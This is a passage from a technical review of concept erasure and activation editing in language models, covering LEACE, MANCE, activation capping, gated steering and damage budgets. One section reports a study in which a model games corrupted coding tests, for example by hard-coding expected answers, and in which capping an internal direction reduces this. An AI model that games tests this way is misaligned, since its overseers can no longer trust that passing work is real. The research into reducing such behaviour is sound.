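I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X|A).

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero, and the second term cannot exceed H(X|A). The paper assumes a finite number of possible representations, each belonging to only one value of the concept. Perfect erasure of a balanced two-valued concept therefore removes at least one bit of information from the representation. The four-point example from the beginning loses exactly one bit, because the projection merges four equally likely points, which carry two bits, into two equally likely points, which carry one bit and contain no information about the concept.

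One bit sounds cheap, but it may be most of what a user wanted. Suppose that a useful label takes two values equally often and matches a balanced concept in 90% of texts. The same argument limits what survives of the label to its own conditional entropy,

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

out of an original 1 bit.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues caution that their bound may be unreachable for some data, as it is in the following example. Each of the concept's two values has 100 texts. In one group, 90 texts are labeled "yes" and 10 "no", and in the other the numbers are swapped. The eraser's output must look the same for both groups, so it can reveal at most 10 "yes" labels and 10 "no" labels in each. The remaining 80 texts per group have to look alike. Even an eraser that knows each text's concept value and label can therefore reveal only a fifth of the labels, or 0.2 bits per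 text.

### Imperfect erasure and the funnel

If some leakage is acceptable, more information can survive. The erasure funnel describes this trade-off as the smallest leakage ε(u) that any eraser can achieve while keeping at least u bits about the original representation. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use bounds from earlier work on privacy:

max(0, u − H(X|A)) ≤ ε(u) ≤ u × I(A; X)/H(X).

The lower bound follows from the equation above, because every bit kept beyond H(X|A) must be about the concept. A crude eraser reaches the upper bound by leaving a random subset of representations unchanged and blanking out the rest, which removes information about the concept and everything else in the same proportion.

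A representation that holds only the useful label and the concept from the 90% example carries 1.47 bits, of which 0.47 remain uncertain once the concept is known. Any eraser that keeps 1 bit would therefore leak at least 0.53 bits about the concept, and the best one would leak at most 0.68.

Linear guardedness is a much weaker condition than perfect erasure because it requires only that the classes have equal averages, not identical distributions. In the earlier example with 90% agreement, LEACE turns the task coordinate into 0.2 or −0.2 when the labels agree and 1.8 or −1.8 when they disagree. No linear classifier can predict the concept from these values. But each of the four label combinations still has a different value, so a nonlinear classifier can recover both labels perfectly, and all 1.47 bits of information about them remain.

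The information limit does not apply to linear erasure, which can keep more than H(X|A) because it leaves the concept available in nonlinear form. A frozen network is nonlinear, so it might still use the concept in that form.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues saw both kinds of failure on synthetic three-dimensional data. INLP and LEACE kept much of the original information but leaked the concept. Two nonlinear erasers hid the concept but lost much of the other information. The researchers' own eraser, which maps each group of representations onto one common distribution, reached the limit only when the groups' probabilities matched. It also has to estimate how the representations are distributed, which is hard in thousands of dimensions. They tested it on word and text embeddings, not inside a frozen language model.

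### Choosing a threshold and layers

For 2DAMA, the amount erased depends on a threshold and on the number of layers edited. Limisiewicz and colleagues tuned each on Llama 2 13B while holding the other fixed. Raising the threshold, which spares more dimensions, preserved more factual gender information but also left more stereotypical bias. They chose a low threshold, 0.05, because they mainly wanted to reduce bias.

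They recommend editing about a third of the layers, starting two thirds of the way through the model and leaving out the top two, which means layers 26 to 37 in Llama 2 13B. They did not search threshold and depth together, so a different number of layers might work better with another threshold. The fraction is also not a safe default for other models, since they suspect that nine layers were too many for Llama 3 8B.

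The best depth varies between models, even for one method. For each of seven behaviours, Raj chose the single layer where adding or subtracting a vector changed the behaviour most. These layers were 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. Raj measured general ability only after choosing the layers, so a layer with a slightly weaker effect on behaviour but much less damage would have been rejected.

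### Capping a component instead of deleting it

Ablation sets a component to zero, or to some other constant, in every token. Activation capping changes it only where it leaves its normal range. To limit an unwanted component to a maximum τ, the edit is

h ← h − v × max(0, h·v − τ),

where h is the representation and v has length one. With τ = 2, a component of 5 becomes 2 and a component of 1 stays at 1. Ablation would set both to zero.

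Capping also disturbs overlapping features less than ablation does. A frozen unit that reads a direction with cosine 0.6 to v changes by 0.6 times the amount removed. For the component of 5, the unit changes by 1.8 with the cap and 3 with ablation. For the component of 1, it doesn't change with the cap and changes by 0.6 with ablation.

A new classifier can still pick out the tokens that were above the limit, because capping leaves them all exactly at τ, which is still a high reading. Capping is therefore suited to controlling behaviour, but it cannot replace LEACE when the aim is to make a concept unreadable.

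*The Assistant Axis* (2026) introduced capping for a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other characters. When the model drifted too far from the assistant persona, capping raised the component along this direction to a minimum value. The researchers set that minimum at the 25th percentile of readings from 912,000 responses, and had to cap several layers at once to see a useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

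The result is encouraging, and these models are larger than most in the literature on erasure. But the researchers chose the percentile and the layers using the same prompts and benchmarks they used to report the outcome, which tends to make the chosen setting look better than it is. Also, a minimum adds part of a direction instead of removing it, so this study does not show how much damage a maximum would do.

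In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that a program could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. They found a direction that separates reasoning in which the model decides to cheat from reasoning in which it declines. At layer 35, they set a maximum for the activation along this direction in every reasoning token.

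| Intervention | Corrupted problems on which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Capping | 3% or less |
| Written rules against cheating in the prompt | 2% |
| Adding an optimised vector to every reasoning token | 0% |

The model solved 75% of ordinary problems without any intervention, and capping did not significantly change that share. This is weak evidence that editing fewer tokens reduces damage, because the model solved 82% with the optimised vector, which changed every reasoning token by the same amount. Meek and colleagues also did not compare the cap with full ablation of the same direction. They expect written rules to become less effective in long conversations, which would be a reason to prefer an internal edit even though the rules worked just as well here.

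A cap also needs a new threshold when the distribution of readings changes. Meek and colleagues set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new thresholds when they applied their cap to natural-language tasks. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated on English for the assistant direction did not transfer to other languages.

### Editing only some inputs

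A gate can switch the whole edit on or off depending on the input. Conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024, steers the model only if the input meets a condition. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) explains that CAST checks the condition by computing the cosine between the model's current representation and a condition vector, which marks the kind of input that needs the edit. The same gate could control a projection, although the tests described here used it for steering.

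The benefit of gating an edit depends on the gate's errors. If the edit lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 4 points and the gate wrongly applies it to 5% of them, the average loss is only 0.2 points. Accuracy still drops by the full 4 points on the wrongly edited inputs, which are likely to be the ones most similar to the target, such as a medical question that resembles a request for poison. A benchmark of general questions could easily miss them. The unwanted behaviour also remains on any target inputs that don't trigger the gate.

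*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) shows that CAST's effects vary widely between models. In Gemma 2 2B, CAST's gate often stayed closed, so it barely reduced toxic text and did no harm to general ability. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAST worsened both perplexity and MMLU accuracy. The trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving general ability was much better in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the researchers suggest that larger models give the gate more information. CAST checks once whether to steer, then steers the entire response, while the paper's proposed method adjusts the strength of the edit as needed.

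Collateral damage also depends on how researchers choose a gate. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of collateral damage from edits to representations, chose the gate with the best F1 score at separating harmful from benign prompts. That score counts every false alarm equally, whether the edit would ruin the answer or barely alter it. *GAPS* (2026) adds gates for individual dimensions. One selects the dimensions that encode the behaviour, and another checks whether each currently needs changing.

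A gated or capped edit is no longer a single affine map, so the proof of linear guardedness does not cover it.

### Keeping edits near natural representations

MANCE, which Avitan and colleagues published in July 2026, limits each edit based on where it would move the representation. Each representation consists of several thousand numbers, but the representations that real text produces are thought to lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Avitan and colleagues predict that an edit along this surface will disturb other concepts less than an equally effective edit that leaves it.

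Starting from the unedited representations, MANCE repeats the following steps up to 60 times:

1. Train a small nonlinear network to predict the concept, and retrain it from scratch every eight rounds.
2. For each representation, find the direction of change that most affects the network's prediction.
3. Find the nearest unedited representations of real text, and work out the main directions in which they vary.
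4. Keep only the part of the change that lies in those directions, giving more weight to those with more variation.
5. Move the representation by at most 10% of its average distance to those neighbours.

The edit therefore differs for each representation, whereas LEACE applies the same affine map to all of them. The edit can also remove nonlinear traces of the concept, because the network that guides it is nonlinear.

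The full method, MANCE++, starts with two quick linear steps. The first, LEACE, makes the class averages equal. The classes may still differ in their spread, which a nonlinear classifier can use to tell them apart, so the second step, a projection called CovMatch, removes the two directions in which the spread differs most.

### Comparing leakage at equal damage

A method can score better on damage because it erases less, or better on erasure because it does more damage. To compare erasers fairly, Avitan and colleagues set a damage budget, which is a limit on how far accuracy on a control concept may fall. For each method, they chose the step within the budget whose leakage was closest to chance. They also counted the settings in which each method stayed within the budget, because its average covers only those settings.

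They erased sycophancy, gender and safety separately in the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, which made 39 settings. The control was profession for gender, helpfulness for safety, and which answer a text favors for sycophancy. The table gives the average leakage to a new nonlinear classifier, in percentage points above chance, with the number of settings within the budget in brackets.

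| Method | Control loss of 1 point or less | Control loss of 5 points or less |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| LEACE, then CovMatch | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| MANCE alone | 5.3 (35) | 1.8 (39) |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 1.4 (38) | 0.7 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

LEACE did little damage to the controls but left a lot of information that a nonlinear classifier could detect. This is expected, since LEACE is guaranteed to protect only against linear classifiers. MANCE++ removed nearly all of the remaining leakage in the settings where it stayed within the damage budget. But under the stricter budget, leaving out CovMatch gave slightly less leakage and kept five more settings within the limit, so CovMatch appears worthwhile only if a little more damage is acceptable.

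Gender was the hardest concept to erase, presumably because it is closely tied to profession, which served as its control. MANCE++ reduced gender leakage to chance in 3 of the 13 models with a 1-point budget and in 12 with a 5-point budget.

Avitan and colleagues' description of sycophancy as already solved by linear methods is true of LEACE followed by CovMatch, but not of LEACE alone. After LEACE, the nonlinear classifier still predicted sycophancy with 69% accuracy on average, and 92% in Mistral 7B, compared with an average of 56% for always guessing the more common class. Adding CovMatch lowered the classifier's average accuracy to 56% and reduced performance on the control by an average of 0.9 points.

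To test whether the manifold matters, the researchers also ran a version of MANCE++ that could move representations in any direction. It stayed within the 1-point budget in only 20 settings and left 5.7 points of leakage in those. This supports their hypothesis, but the altered version also used a fixed step size instead of a limit based on each representation's neighbours, so some of its damage may come from steps that were too long.

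The selection procedure favours methods that work in many steps. Avitan and colleagues chose the best step by its test scores and then reported those same scores. With 2,400 test examples, a measured accuracy near 50% shifts by about one point by chance, so a method with dozens of steps has many opportunities to land close to the target, while LEACE has only one. This could account for a point or so of the difference, but not for a gap of 17 points. The comparison with Obliviator, a rival nonlinear eraser, is harder to interpret because it is within the 1-point budget in all 39 settings in one table but in only 13 in another.

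### What a damage budget protects

The controls in these tests measure whether a retrained classifier can still find the information, not whether a frozen model can still use it. INLP stayed within the 1-point limit as often as LEACE, even though it usually removes many more dimensions and ruins the text that models generate when they are edited at several layers. MANCE might suit frozen layers better than other erasers because it keeps representations close to ones those layers have processed before. Avitan and colleagues did not test this by generating text with an edited model.

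MANCE would also be slow to use that way. Fitting and applying it in one setting took about eight minutes, compared with four seconds for LEACE. It also requires another search for neighbours for every new representation.

The choice of control can decide whether a method passes. In a separate test on photographs of faces, Avitan and colleagues erased each of 40 attributes, such as wearing lipstick. They measured damage on the five other attributes least correlated with the target and on the five most correlated. LEACE stayed within a 1-point budget for 39 attributes with the weakly correlated controls but only 20 with the strongly correlated ones. For MANCE++, the numbers were 39 and 19. The language tests had only one control per target, so they can't be used to tell how much the choice of control matters.

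Very small budgets are also hard to verify. Besides the 3-point limit on multiple-choice losses, Raj tried limits of 1 and 5 points on the same 56 combinations of model, behaviour and sign. A setting passed retesting on new questions if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit.

| Limit, points | Combinations with a usable strength above zero | Survived retesting |
|---|---|---|
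| 1 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, so almost all the failures came from the capability test. The test's strict confidence bound may account for some of them, as it may at 3 points. Suppose an edit changes whether 5% of 1,500 answers are right, half for better and half for worse. Accuracy stays the same, but the edit fails because the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.1 points below zero. Showing that an edit stays within the 1-point limit therefore requires many more questions or an edit that changes very few answers.

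These edits added or subtracted vectors, so the survival rates do not carry over to projection. Raj's procedure does carry over, and it avoids the weakness in the MANCE comparison by choosing settings on one set of questions and testing them on another. However, it only limits the kinds of damage it measures, and perplexity was not part of the budget. Among the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, the loss on ordinary text grew with the size of the edit relative to the representation (a rank correlation of 0.82), so a limit on perplexity would have favoured weaker edits.
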